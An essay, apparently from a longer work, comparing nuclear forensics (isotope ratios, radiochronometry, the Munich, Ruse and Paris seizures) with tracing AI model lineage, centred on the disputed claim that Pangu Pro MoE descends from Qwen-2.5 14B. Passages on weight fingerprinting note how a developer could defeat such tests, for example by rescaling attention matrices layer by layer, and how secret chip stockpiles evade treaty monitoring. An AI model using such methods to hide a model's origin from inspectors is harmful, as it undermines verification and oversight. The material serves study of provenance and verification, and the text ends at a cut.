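# Nuclear forensic signatures and their counterparts in trained AI models

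## What nuclear forensics reads, and what a trained model contains

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of uranium, plutonium and other radioactive material to work out how, when and where someone made it, and what they meant to do with it. The name probably dates from the early 1990s, when smuggled material from the former Soviet Union began turning up in Europe and prosecutors needed laboratory evidence for court. The methods are older, and the United States used them to confirm the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, by analysing samples that aircraft had caught on air filters (Mayer and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Forensics*).

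A trained AI model is also the end product of a long and expensive process, and someone who finds one without documentation has much the same questions about it: what the developer started from, how much computing, what data and what recipe they used, and when they trained it. If the developer will not answer, the finished model may be the only evidence, just as a nuclear laboratory may have only a few grams of powder.

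### What a laboratory can read in nuclear material

Fedchenko (2015), in *The New Nuclear Forensics*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains why such material keeps traces of its past. Uranium passes through a series of plants on its way from ore to fuel to waste, and each step leaves a mark in it. Researchers can work backwards from the mark to the process because the possible physical and chemical processes are limited in number and at least roughly known. A measurable property that carries information about origin or history in this way is called a signature, and four kinds matter here.

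- Isotope ratios. Isotopes are versions of one element whose atoms differ in mass. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Plutonium forms in reactors, and the proportions of its isotopes depend on the type of reactor and on how long the fuel stayed inside.
- Trace impurities. Ore brings small amounts of other elements with it, and chemical processing adds more. In natural uranium the pattern of impurities points to the kind of rock that the ore came from.
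- Particle shape. Under an electron microscope the grains of a powder differ in size and form. Fedchenko, in *Nuclear forensic analysis*, notes that the form of a uranium particle can indicate the temperature at which it formed, and so the production process.
- Age since purification. Radioactive atoms decay into other elements at a known rate. Chemical purification strips out these decay products, which then build up again, so their concentration gives the time since the last purification. This kind of dating is radiochronometry.

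Analysts can determine the age of nuclear material without any outside reference, because decay rates are the same everywhere. Mayer and Glaser call this kind of signature predictive. An impurity pattern is comparative, so like a human fingerprint, it is of little use without something to match it against. When Mayer and Glaser wrote, the reference collections needed for matching were still at an early stage, and access was a problem because the data are sensitive. Analysts can instead rule out candidate plants. One-to-one matches like those in DNA evidence are unusual.

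In Fedchenko's scheme, an investigation begins with characterization, which measures the sample. Interpretation then relates the measurements to known production methods, and reconstruction adds other evidence, such as satellite pictures, trade records, and intelligence reports. In smuggling and terrorism cases, reconstruction is called attribution. It is harder than measuring the sample because it has to identify a place or a person.

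A seizure at Munich airport in August 1994 shows the difference. Acting on an intelligence tip, the authorities arrested a man who had flown in from Moscow with 363 grams of plutonium, 122 grams of uranium and 210 grams of lithium metal in his suitcase. Mayer and Glaser report that the laboratory characterized the material very well. The plutonium was 87 percent plutonium-239, close to weapon grade. Its particles had several distinct shapes, which suggested more than one production process, and the grains were much finer than reference samples from a German fuel plant. Dating put its production at the end of 1979, give or take half a year. The isotope ratios fitted the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design, and ruled out western light-water reactors. Yet the case, which involved people in Germany, Russia and Spain, was never fully resolved. Russian experts did not publish their own analysis, and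 a two-year government inquiry examined the role of Germany's foreign intelligence service.

Full investigations of this kind are rare. By the end of 2013, the trafficking database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, listed 2,477 incidents. About fifteen a year involved nuclear material, and laboratories had carried out a comprehensive forensic study in about sixty cases in total.

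### What an investigator holds when holding a model

A large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, usually reaches its users as a folder of files. Weights, the billions of numbers set during training, take up nearly all the space. The files store them as tensors, which are named tables of fixed size, with several for each layer of the model. A short configuration file describes the architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers and how they connect. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces that the model processes.

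Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a tool for testing whether two models have a common origin, examines these same parts. It starts with structural checks because they are quick, though they are not the strongest evidence, and examines the weights if the metadata don't settle the question. As Cisco points out, a configuration file cannot show whether a developer copied the weights or trained them independently. The file is also plain text that anyone can edit, but the sizes in it must match the tensors or the model will not run.

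The folder is missing much of the evidence of how the model was made. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogue dozens of traces that making an AI system can leave for an investigator, including raw and cleaned data, checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through training), the settings and error rates of the run, the code, payments to data brokers, and contracts and usage logs for rented hardware. The finished model is one of these traces. An investigator with a warrant for the developer's offices might find many of the others, but one who has only a downloaded copy is in the position of the Munich laboratory and has to infer them.

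Developers make models in several ways, which differ in how the new weights relate to those of earlier models. Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program processes up to trillions of tokens of text in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, and the new weights usually stay close to the old ones. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and rarely works unless the models share an ancestor. Lineage is the descent of one model's weights from another's, as in fine-tuning and merging. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without passing on any weights, so the two models' weights may have nothing in common.

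Mixture of experts is an architecture in which part of each layer consists of several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. This complicates any test of lineage because the tensors of such a model differ in number and shape from those of an ordinary one.

A single model can have many sources. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* recommends replacing the country-of-origin label with an ancestry graph that can include base weights, datasets, distillation teachers, merged checkpoints and the models that generated synthetic training data. The publisher's name identifies who released the model, which may be a small part of its origins.

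How much of this an outsider can examine depends on the developer. Lecture slides from the USC INK Lab distinguish fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia, which have public weights, data and training code, from open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, whose data and training are private. Closed models such as GPT-4o return text, sometimes with word probabilities. An investigator who has the weights can compare tensors number by number and run the model on any input for as long as necessary, while one who has only the outputs can just query the model for as long as the provider allows.

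Air sampling is the nearest nuclear parallel to working from a model's outputs. In the autumn of 1944, as Fedchenko describes in his account of the field's wartime origins, a few American aircraft collected air over Germany and a laboratory tested it for xenon-133, a radioactive gas that every working reactor releases and that does not occur naturally in the atmosphere. The laboratory found none. A positive result would have shown that a reactor was running, but not how much plutonium, if any, was inside it.

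### Process signatures and source signatures

A process signature shows how something was made, and everything made the same way shares it. A source signature points to one maker, one place or one training run. The isotope ratios of the Munich plutonium were a process signature for the RBMK design. The Soviet Union had several RBMK reactors, and any of them, run the same way, would have produced similar plutonium. To identify one plant, analysts would have needed reference material from the candidate plants that differed enough to exclude all but one.

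The same distinction applies to a model's architecture and its weights. Two developers who have read the same papers can build networks with identical layer counts and the same tokenizer without exchanging a file. Cisco's written definition of provenance deliberately excludes shared architecture, shared tokenizer, shared training data and matching benchmark scores, and counts only a causal chain through which one model's weights derive from another's. It is this narrow because a looser definition might extend licence claims to every model in an architecture family and would give auditors many false positives. Cisco's definition is still somewhat wider than lineage because it counts distillation as a link in the chain.

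A close resemblance between two sets of weights is weak evidence that they are related unless investigators know how alike unrelated models are. They can learn this from a background population, which is a set of unrelated models or, in nuclear forensics, unrelated ore samples. Background populations are easier to assemble for AI models, because thousands of open-weight models are free to download, while nuclear reference data are sensitive and often unavailable. However, investigators outside a company cannot include its closed models, because they don't have access to the weights.

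### Four questions for every comparison

A signature can be easy to measure and still be poor evidence. Four questions help to judge how strong the evidence is in either field.

1. What causes it? Radioactive decay follows from physics and leaves little room for dispute. The habits of one factory, or one developer's preferences, can change from year to year.
2. What does it identify: a method, a maker or a single run? The age of a plutonium sample narrows down a date and names nobody.
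3. Does it survive later processing? A second purification resets the age of plutonium, but chemistry alone leaves the isotope ratios essentially as they were.
4. Can someone fake it, and at what cost? Altering isotope ratios takes an enrichment plant or a stock of other material to blend in. Altering a number in a weight file takes a laptop, though doing it without damaging the model may take a good deal more.

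The two fields are likely to differ most on the question of faking, because people can copy weights exactly and edit them at will. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it over 3 million times a month when the paper was written, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing the copies.

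All this would matter a good deal if governments agreed to limit the training of large models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. The treaty's statement of purpose follows Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring. The treaty would prohibit post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴. It would cover clusters from the size of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which at peak speed would take about a week to reach the monitoring limit and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on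 tracking chips to catch violations. But in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie, who favour tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips themselves, list secret chip production and secret stockpiles of unmonitored chips among the ways around such a system. If a model trained on those chips came to light, inspectors would have its weights but no declared run to match them to, and they would have to judge from the weights whether the developer had broken the limit.

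Research has begun on the easier case, in which the developer cooperates. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents protocols that let a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights, for example by committing to the run's random seed in advance. The developer of an undeclared model presumably would not cooperate in this way.

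Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty decades ago. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the IAEA's earlier safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Environmental sampling helps inspectors detect secret nuclear activity. They wipe surfaces with cotton swipes, and Fedchenko writes that the IAEA's own laboratory could reportedly detect 70 femtograms (70 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams) of plutonium-239. It is an open question whether model weights contain comparable traces.

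### Who has drawn the nuclear comparison

Most comparisons of AI with nuclear technology have focused on treaties. Baker's report was, as far as Baker could tell, the first to look closely at verification. It concludes that substantial preparation, involving chips and inspections, would reduce the foreseeable problems of checking rules on AI training to a size that nuclear arms control has already managed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes into more detail and borrows particular IAEA practices, such as tamper-evident cameras and checks of a building's design to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise concentrates on finding chips and on showing that known data centres are not running a large training job. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute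 Governance* (2025) does mention environmental sampling, as one layer of an IAEA system that it presents as an example to follow, and credits that system with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) makes the most fine-grained comparison. Krawec takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each, both in model development and in computing hardware. In three worked examples, Krawec rates feasibility as high for a database of public information, medium for voluntary reporting by developers, and low for an itemised inventory of data-centre hardware, which would need an authority with the power to demand it. Krawec notes that many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material and that several do not. The first two examples are among those that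 do not. The nuclear version of the inventory does rely on measurement, but the AI version is a count of machines. The comparison hardly covers nuclear forensics, which consists entirely of measuring material.

Deepesh Chaudhari, founder of the ML Model Attribution Challenge, compares the challenge's task to nuclear forensics. Participants tried to identify the base model behind each fine-tuned model from its text outputs. Chaudhari would like to see an international body similar to the working group through which nuclear laboratories and police forces cooperate, but he concedes that AI is harder to trace because it is far more widely available than nuclear technology. He does not say which features of a model might correspond to which nuclear signatures.

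Other writers on AI forensics have borrowed their vocabulary from fields besides nuclear forensics. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, list a suspicious model's type and creators among the things an investigator should determine. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) classifies the same task as "ballistics", after the matching of bullets to guns.

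Some papers on AI training data use the word "isotope" as a metaphor. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022) proposes that people add a distinctive visual mark to their images. If someone later trains an image classifier on them, the classifier will give the associated label a higher probability whenever the mark is present, and over many images that difference amounts to statistical proof that the marked images were used. Such a mark is a kind of watermark, planted so that it can be recognised later, whereas the isotope ratio of a uranium sample is closer to a fingerprint, a signature that nobody put there on purpose. *Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (2025) uses the term for traces of training text in a model's answers. Its experiments gave closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 passages from copyrighted news articles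 and looked for signs that the passages had been in their training data.

Krawec comes closest to a systematic match, but goes tool by tool. No published study appears to take isotope ratios, impurities, particle shape and age in turn and examine what in a trained model's weights does the same job.

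## Isotope ratios and inherited weights: the Bulgarian uranium of 1999 and Pangu Pro MoE

Just after midnight on 29 May 1999, guards at Ruse, where the road from Bulgaria crosses the Danube into Romania, became suspicious of a driver whose car was very clean and carried almost no luggage. They searched the car and found a certificate in Cyrillic for the purchase of "99.99% uranium 235". They also found a lead container inside an air compressor in the boot. It held a glass ampoule, packed in yellow wax, that contained about four grams of fine black powder. According to press reports, the driver told police he had bought the uranium in Moldova and was taking it back there because he had failed to sell it in Turkey.

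*Nonproliferation Nuclear Forensics* (Hutcheon, Kristo and Knight, 2015) describes the investigation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory where they worked. The US State Department had the ampoule sent there about a year after the seizure. A team from Livermore and several other laboratories spent about nine months studying the powder and its packaging.

### What uranium-236 showed

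The powder was uranium oxide. About 72.7 percent of its uranium atoms were uranium-235, a high enough proportion for use in a weapon. Another 14.0 percent were uranium-238, 12.1 percent uranium-236 and 1.2 percent uranium-234. Livermore measured these proportions with three kinds of mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass, and the results agreed.

The 12.1 percent uranium-236 is unusual because nature contains almost none. The isotope forms when a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting, which happens in about one in seven absorptions in a slow-neutron reactor. Its half-life is about 23 million years, so very little of it decays within decades. Even traces of reactor-made isotopes can be informative. Fedchenko's book describes a confiscated sample in which traces of uranium-232 and plutonium showed that part of the material had been in a reactor. A 12 percent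 share means that most of the Bulgarian uranium must have spent a long time in a reactor.

The proportions can be used to estimate roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor. Hutcheon and colleagues put the original enrichment at about 90 percent, so 100 atoms of fresh fuel would include about 90 of uranium-235 and 9 of uranium-238. The reactor consumes little uranium-238, so if those 9 atoms make up 14 percent of the uranium at the end, only about 64 uranium atoms are left. About 47 of them are uranium-235, which means the reactor has used up nearly half of the original uranium-235. Of the roughly 43 atoms used, about 8 have become uranium-236 and most of the others have split.

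The team made its own estimate with ORIGEN2, a program that simulates how fuel changes in a reactor. The best match was a burn-up (the heat drawn from each tonne of fuel) of about 350,000 megawatt-days. Splitting a gram of uranium yields roughly one megawatt-day, so about 350 kilograms of each tonne had split, close to the 36 atoms in 100 that the isotope proportions imply.

After the fuel left the reactor, somebody dissolved it and recovered the uranium. This reprocessing separates uranium from plutonium and from the fragments of split atoms because these elements behave differently in solution. The isotopes of uranium all have 92 electrons and form the same compounds, so reprocessing leaves their proportions almost unchanged. Changing the proportions requires either blending with uranium of another composition or a process that responds to the small difference in mass, such as enrichment,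 which is far more laborious than chemistry.

Reprocessing did leave traces in the powder: about two parts per billion of plutonium, a little radioactive caesium from split atoms, and raised levels of sulphur, chlorine and bromine, which Hutcheon and colleagues attribute to the chemicals the plant used. Nine separate radioactive clocks gave a date of around 30 October 1993 for the last purification. The low level of plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14 years, suggested that the spent fuel had sat for 10 to 20 years before the plant reprocessed it.

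Some isotope ratios survive processing better than others. The ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 in a uranium oxide depends on the water the plant used, so it can indicate where the plant is, as Fedchenko's book explains. Rain near Moscow, for example, contains less oxygen-18 than rain near Gibraltar. But processing the uranium again with different water can replace the oxygen. Lead isotope ratios differ strongly between uranium deposits, but lead is so common that contamination can blur the signature after a few processing steps. Uranium's own isotopes are better evidence of a material's past because every plant tries to keep the uranium.

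### From a region to a plant

The isotopes alone ruled out most American weapons uranium, which contains about 93 percent uranium-235. The Bulgarian sample's original enrichment of about 90 percent was consistent with Soviet production. The simulations suggested that the uranium had been irradiated in a light-water reactor of some kind, perhaps a research reactor for naval propulsion or one for testing materials.

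The packaging supported the same conclusion. The wax was yellow because of barium chromate, a pigment that western countries have largely given up but that manufacturers still used in eastern Europe, China, India and Brazil. The paper contained fibres from a mixture of trees typical of eastern Europe. Smith adds in *Chemical and Isotopic Signatures for Transboundary Nuclear Source and Route Attribution* that the lead of the container did not match American ore. Hutcheon and colleagues concluded that the preponderance of the evidence indicated an origin in the former Soviet Union, but they did not name a plant.

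French police seized a second sample in July 2001, when they arrested a man in Paris who was offering 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The sample was half a gram of black powder in a glass ampoule, inside a lead cylinder with the same yellow wax as the Bulgarian one. *Nuclear Forensics* (Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, 2016), a review in the journal *Analytical Chemistry*, compares Livermore's analysis of the Bulgarian powder with the French atomic energy commission's analysis of the Paris powder.

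| Measurement | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 (percent of uranium atoms) | 1.176 ± 0.004 | 1.17 ± 0.02 |
| Uranium-235 | 72.69 ± 0.03 | 72.57 ± 0.86 |
| Uranium-236 | 12.13 ± 0.02 | 12.15 ± 0.14 |
| Uranium-238 | 14.00 ± 0.03 | 14.11 ± 0.08 |
| Plutonium per part of uranium | 2.8 parts per billion | 2.2 parts per billion |
| Last purification | November 1993 (± 50 days) | November 1994 (± 100 days) |

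Two unrelated plants would be very unlikely to both produce these proportions, especially 12 percent uranium-236. Keegan and colleagues infer that the two samples probably came from the same country, facility and process. But the dates are a year apart, so the powders came from different batches. Most likely, one plant processed a stock of similar fuel over at least a year.

In June 2011, police in Chisinau, Moldova, arrested several people who were trying to sell about four grams of highly enriched uranium, again in a lead cylinder. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation, reported that FBI agents flew the material to the United States and that, according to Moldovan authorities, a preliminary Livermore report found it strikingly similar to the earlier two samples. American officials, most of them unnamed, said all three came from the Mayak plant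 in the Urals, which produced fuel for Russia's first warheads. They also feared that the thieves still had a larger cache and that the three samples were meant to advertise it.

The published measurements support an origin in the former Soviet Union and a common source for the first two samples, but the identification of the plant relies on what officials said about classified work. The Livermore report on the Chisinau sample is not public, and Keegan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported an analysis of that sample. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Russia refused to supply information and did not acknowledge that any material was missing. Seven smugglers went to court in Bulgaria, France and Moldova, and officials regarded all of them as minor figures.

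### Why the laboratory needed a library

Hutcheon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison. A point-to-point comparison checks one sample against another, as with the Ruse and Paris samples, and can show that both have the same origin but not what that origin is. A point-to-population comparison checks a sample against a database of hundreds or thousands of materials of known origin, and can identify the plant it came from if the database covers that plant.

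The method works well when the records are open. Workers at Hanford, the site in Washington State where the United States made plutonium during the Second World War, dug a safe out of a waste trench and found a glass bottle inside containing several hundred milligrams of plutonium. Keegan and colleagues recount how analysts combined the isotope ratios with a model of the reactor and traced the plutonium to the X-10 reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It had been part of the first batch that Hanford's separation plant processed. The investigators knew which American reactors existed at the time and how operators had run them. The team that examined the Bulgarian powder had no such knowledge of the Soviet naval and research reactors.

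An isotope ratio can also rule out a country of origin without a reference library. When police in the Australian state of Victoria found two uranium powders during a raid on a drug laboratory, scientists measured 0.44 and 0.41 percent uranium-235, less than natural uranium contains, and some uranium-236. Both findings imply industrial processing that Australia does not do, since it has no enrichment plants.

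Building a library is slow work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007) reported that its scientists first signed contracts with the main American fuel suppliers for samples and manufacturing data, then a five-year agreement with Kazakhstan's state nuclear company for ore samples, and then a similar one with Tajikistan. The library that Livermore used on the Chisinau sample is classified and includes particles that intelligence sources collected around the world.

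Russia and western Europe have also cooperated on such collections. Fedchenko describes a database of nuclear fuels that a European Commission institute in Karlsruhe and the Bochvar Institute in Moscow opened in December 1997 to identify smuggled material. Each side kept part of its data restricted and answered only specific queries about it from the other.

The IAEA has collected far more, including its swipe sample results, but its rules forbid it to share them. In 2008 an international working group of nuclear forensic laboratories proposed a network of national libraries, because a single world database was never realistic. Each government would keep its own records and answer questions from others. Fedchenko lists several reasons why states might be slow to build these libraries, including the cost and the fact that a state with a good library finds it harder to deny that stolen material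 was its own.

The last reason fits the Bulgarian case. Visitors to former Soviet plants recognised the ampoule as the kind those plants use to archive samples of each production run, and a Livermore chemist suggested that a plant might have dozens on its shelves. If so, the thief may have taken the ampoule from the reference collection that could identify it.

### The claim about Pangu Pro MoE

In early July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that used a different kind of reference collection. It claimed that Huawei had derived its new model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Qwen-2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Huawei had said that it trained the model from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) lists six authors without an institution, and nobody appears to have established publicly who they are.

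Qwen-2.5 14B is a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights, while Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts. Pangu Pro MoE was allegedly made from Qwen-2.5 14B by upcycling, in which a developer copies the feed-forward part of each layer several times, turns the copies into experts, and continues training so that they specialise. The attention part of each layer can stay unchanged. Attention determines, for each token, how much the model draws on the tokens before it. It uses four matrices per layer, for queries, keys, values and output (Q, K, V and O).

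Yoon and colleagues chose these matrices for their fingerprint because upcycling changes the feed-forward weights directly and because a developer could easily alter the smaller parameters. Their test has four steps.

1. For each layer, take each of the four matrices and compute the standard deviation of all its entries, which measures how widely they spread around their average. A model with 48 layers then gives four lists of 48 numbers.
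2. Normalise each list by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. This removes differences of overall scale and leaves the pattern, that is, in which layers the weights spread more widely and in which less.
3. If the two models differ in depth, stretch the shorter list to the length of the longer one, filling in the missing values along straight lines between neighbouring layers.
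4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists, a number between −1 and 1 that equals 1 when the patterns coincide. Each pair of models gets four correlations, one per matrix type, and the authors take high values on several of them as a sign of common descent.

For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, with a mean of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models from several developers, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weight curves of Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B also nearly coincided, while those of two Qwen models, one dense and one a mixture of experts, differed clearly.

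Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models whose ancestry is public. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two models' curves are almost identical. Two community models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning also kept their parent's curves. The closest precedent is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from its own dense Qwen-1.8B. Its attention curves remained similar to the original's, although the match matters less because Alibaba had announced the descent.

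Two things were hard to reconcile with the claim that Pangu Pro MoE descends from a Qwen model. Pangu Pro MoE has a different tokenizer, so its numbered pieces of text do not correspond to Qwen's. The paper making the claim speculates that Huawei gave random starting values to the tokens that did not match. Huawei's technical report also says the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which is as much as many developers use to train a large model from scratch. (The conclusion of the paper making the claim gives 15 trillion.) If the claim is right, the inherited pattern survived both the change of tokenizer and this training.

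### Huawei's denial and the insider's account

Noah's Ark Lab, the Huawei research division behind the model, rejected the accusation in a public statement about a day after the paper appeared. The lab said it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It cited the architecture, which divides the experts into groups to balance the load across chips, as original work. The lab acknowledged that some of the code drew on other open-source projects and said it had kept the copyright notices their licences require.

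Within days, an anonymous writer who claimed to belong to the Pangu team posted an account on GitHub that contradicted the lab. By this account, one group inside Noah's Ark, under pressure to catch up with competitors, had taken Qwen models, enlarged them, trained them further and passed them off as Huawei's own. The account is most detailed about an earlier Pangu model of about 135 billion parameters, which the writer traced to Qwen 1.5 110B partly because the two models' parameters had nearly identical distributions. HonestAGI's evidence was of much the same kind.

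Neither account is easy to check. The lab had a strong motive to deny the charge and did not explain the correlations in its statement. But it made the denial publicly and under its own name, so it would face consequences if someone proved it false. The insider described internal events in detail that an outsider would find hard to invent, but remained anonymous and provided no logs or checkpoints for readers to test.

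Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to build on the model if they keep the notices. The quarrel was therefore mostly about whether Huawei had told the truth. Pangu's early checkpoints would do much to settle it, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while an upcycled one starts with its parent's. No one appears to have published an independent examination of these checkpoints or of the training logs.

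### How much the correlation can carry

Yoon and colleagues write that the survival of the fingerprint through 13 trillion tokens of training validates their method. This is circular, because the fingerprint survived that training only if Pangu descends from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. The checks on models with known ancestry do not show that a fingerprint can survive so much training, because fine-tuning involves far less than Huawei claimed. If the rest of the technical report is in doubt, it is also uncertain that this model was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

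Two unrelated models can also produce a high correlation. If the weights of some matrix spread more widely with every layer in both models, the two lists both rise and correlate strongly, whatever the reason for the rise. The interpolation step assumes that the values change smoothly from layer to layer. If they do, 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations, and the standard significance test used in the analysis exaggerates how surprising a high correlation is.

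The paper also reports that the patterns appear to reflect training procedures and architectural designs. If so, the pattern is at least partly a process signature. A shared recipe may have a large effect, since correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 even though Alibaba trained several of these models separately, at different sizes, without passing weights from one to another. The correlation of 0.927 is only a little above the top of that range, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models from different companies would reach it.

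Hutcheon and colleagues place most confidence in independent signatures that agree. The Bulgarian investigation had several, since the uranium isotopes, the wood fibres, the pigment and the lead of the container all have different causes. The four attention matrices in a layer are not independent in this way, because they went through the same training run with the same settings, and a cause that produces a resemblance in one may well produce it in all four. The feed-forward weights add some evidence, since upcycling treats them differently, but they come from the same run.

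None of this shows that HonestAGI was wrong. The correlations for Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B are high for all four matrices and stand out from those of the other pairs. But the paper lacks a test that could tell whether Pangu descends from Qwen or merely resembles it, and the accusations of fabrication in its discussion section go well beyond its measurements.

### Tests that look inside the matrices

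Comparing weights entry by entry keeps much more information than comparing standard deviations, each of which reduces tens of millions of weights to a single number. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For two unrelated random matrices with 25 million entries each, it would typically lie within about 0.0002 of zero. Separately trained models are not quite random, but their similarity is still far below a background of 0.3 to 0.7, so even a faint inherited resemblance could stand out.

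This also helps with models from one family. Two models that Alibaba trained separately with the same recipe may have similar layer patterns, but their entries should not line up if each began from its own random weights. The entries of a fine-tuned copy should line up closely with its parent's. However, the matrices must have the same dimensions, or the analyst must first work out which parts correspond.

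Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HuRef*, built a fingerprint on this idea. They found that once pretraining has settled, the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers, hardly changes through later fine-tuning or continued pretraining. Someone hiding a model's ancestry can defeat a direct comparison by reordering the model's internal coordinates, which doesn't change its behaviour. HuRef therefore compares certain products of the model's matrices that such reordering leaves unchanged.

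GhostSpec, a method from 2025, also works with products of attention matrices. It computes their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Its developers report that the fingerprint withstands fine-tuning, the removal of weights and the addition of layers. The products have an advantage over HonestAGI's standard deviations, because they stay the same if a model's developer doubles every entry of Q and halves every entry of K in one layer. The model behaves exactly as before, but the standard deviations change. The normalisation step does not undo this change, because the developer can choose a different factor for each layer.

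Even a more precise similarity score cannot show which of two models descends from the other, because correlation and cosine similarity are symmetric. A high score between models A and B is equally compatible with A descending from B, B descending from A, and both descending from a third model. In the Pangu case, the release dates make descent from Qwen far more plausible than the reverse, because Alibaba published Qwen-2.5 14B in 2024 and Huawei published its model the following year. Two models released a week apart would be harder to order, since a developer may finish a model long before publishing it.

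Nuclear analysts face the same limit when they have only a match, as with the Ruse and Paris samples. But a reactor lowers the uranium-235 in fresh fuel and raises the uranium-236, and chemistry cannot reverse this. Decay clocks also date each sample. To tell which of two related models came first, an investigator needs a comparable one-way change in the weights or evidence from outside them.

### Public repositories and nuclear libraries

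HonestAGI's analysis had a great advantage over Livermore's because outsiders can check it. Its reference collection consisted of files anyone could download, including models from Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, and its measurement used a standard function in common software. A sceptic can repeat the calculation on the same files and add more models to the background population. Nobody outside the US government can do this with the library Livermore used on the Chisinau sample.

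The gaps are different for AI models. The weights of closed models are not public, so only their owners can run a comparison that could show a developer stole them. Most intermediate checkpoints are missing too. If a developer started from a version that its maker never released, the published version would be only a relative of the true parent.

The ancestry labels in a public repository also come from the people who upload the models, whereas a nuclear library can take samples directly from a fuel plant under contract, as Livermore did. If some of the supposedly independent models in the background population are undisclosed descendants of others, they raise the level of similarity that looks normal and make a real descendant harder to notice. A test of whether a developer trained a model from scratch therefore relies on unchecked claims of the same kind.

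### Isotopes and weights as evidence

Analysts can use nuclear physics to calculate how often uranium-235 turns into uranium-236 in a given flow of neutrons, without having seen the fuel. The cause of a match between two models' weights is equally clear when the individual entries line up, because training from separate random starts does not produce the same entries. A match in HonestAGI's layer patterns is harder to explain, because inheritance would produce one, a shared training recipe might too, and no theory predicts how much each contributes.

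Weights can identify a maker better than isotopes, which identify a plant only when compared with a reference library. A close match between two models' weight matrices identifies one particular parent, or at least a training run from which both models descend. DNA is therefore a better analogy than isotopes for tracing the origin of inherited weights.

Both signatures survive ordinary later processing. Reprocessing left the uranium proportions in place, and fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights close to their old values. Analysts know how much processing the uranium signature can survive, but nobody has used an undisputed example to measure whether a parent model's weights remain recognisable after 13 trillion tokens of further training. A developer with enough chips could measure this by publicly upcycling an open model and releasing a checkpoint every trillion tokens.

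The origin of weights is much easier to disguise than the origin of uranium. A developer could defeat HonestAGI's test in a few minutes by rescaling the attention matrices layer by layer, and only a method that measures the products of those matrices would still detect that the weights were inherited.

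## Enrichment and training compute: what the product says about the effort

The uranium in the Ruse powder was about 90 percent uranium-235 before it went into a reactor, compared with 0.7 percent in natural uranium, so an enrichment plant must have done a great deal of work to produce it. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which they can calculate from the proportions of uranium-235 and two assumptions about how the plant operated. A laboratory can therefore estimate the work per kilogram from a gram of the enriched uranium.

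The nearest equivalent to enrichment for an AI model is training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train it, which MIRI's draft treaty would limit. Inspectors who found an undeclared model would have to estimate its training compute from the finished weights.

### Separative work

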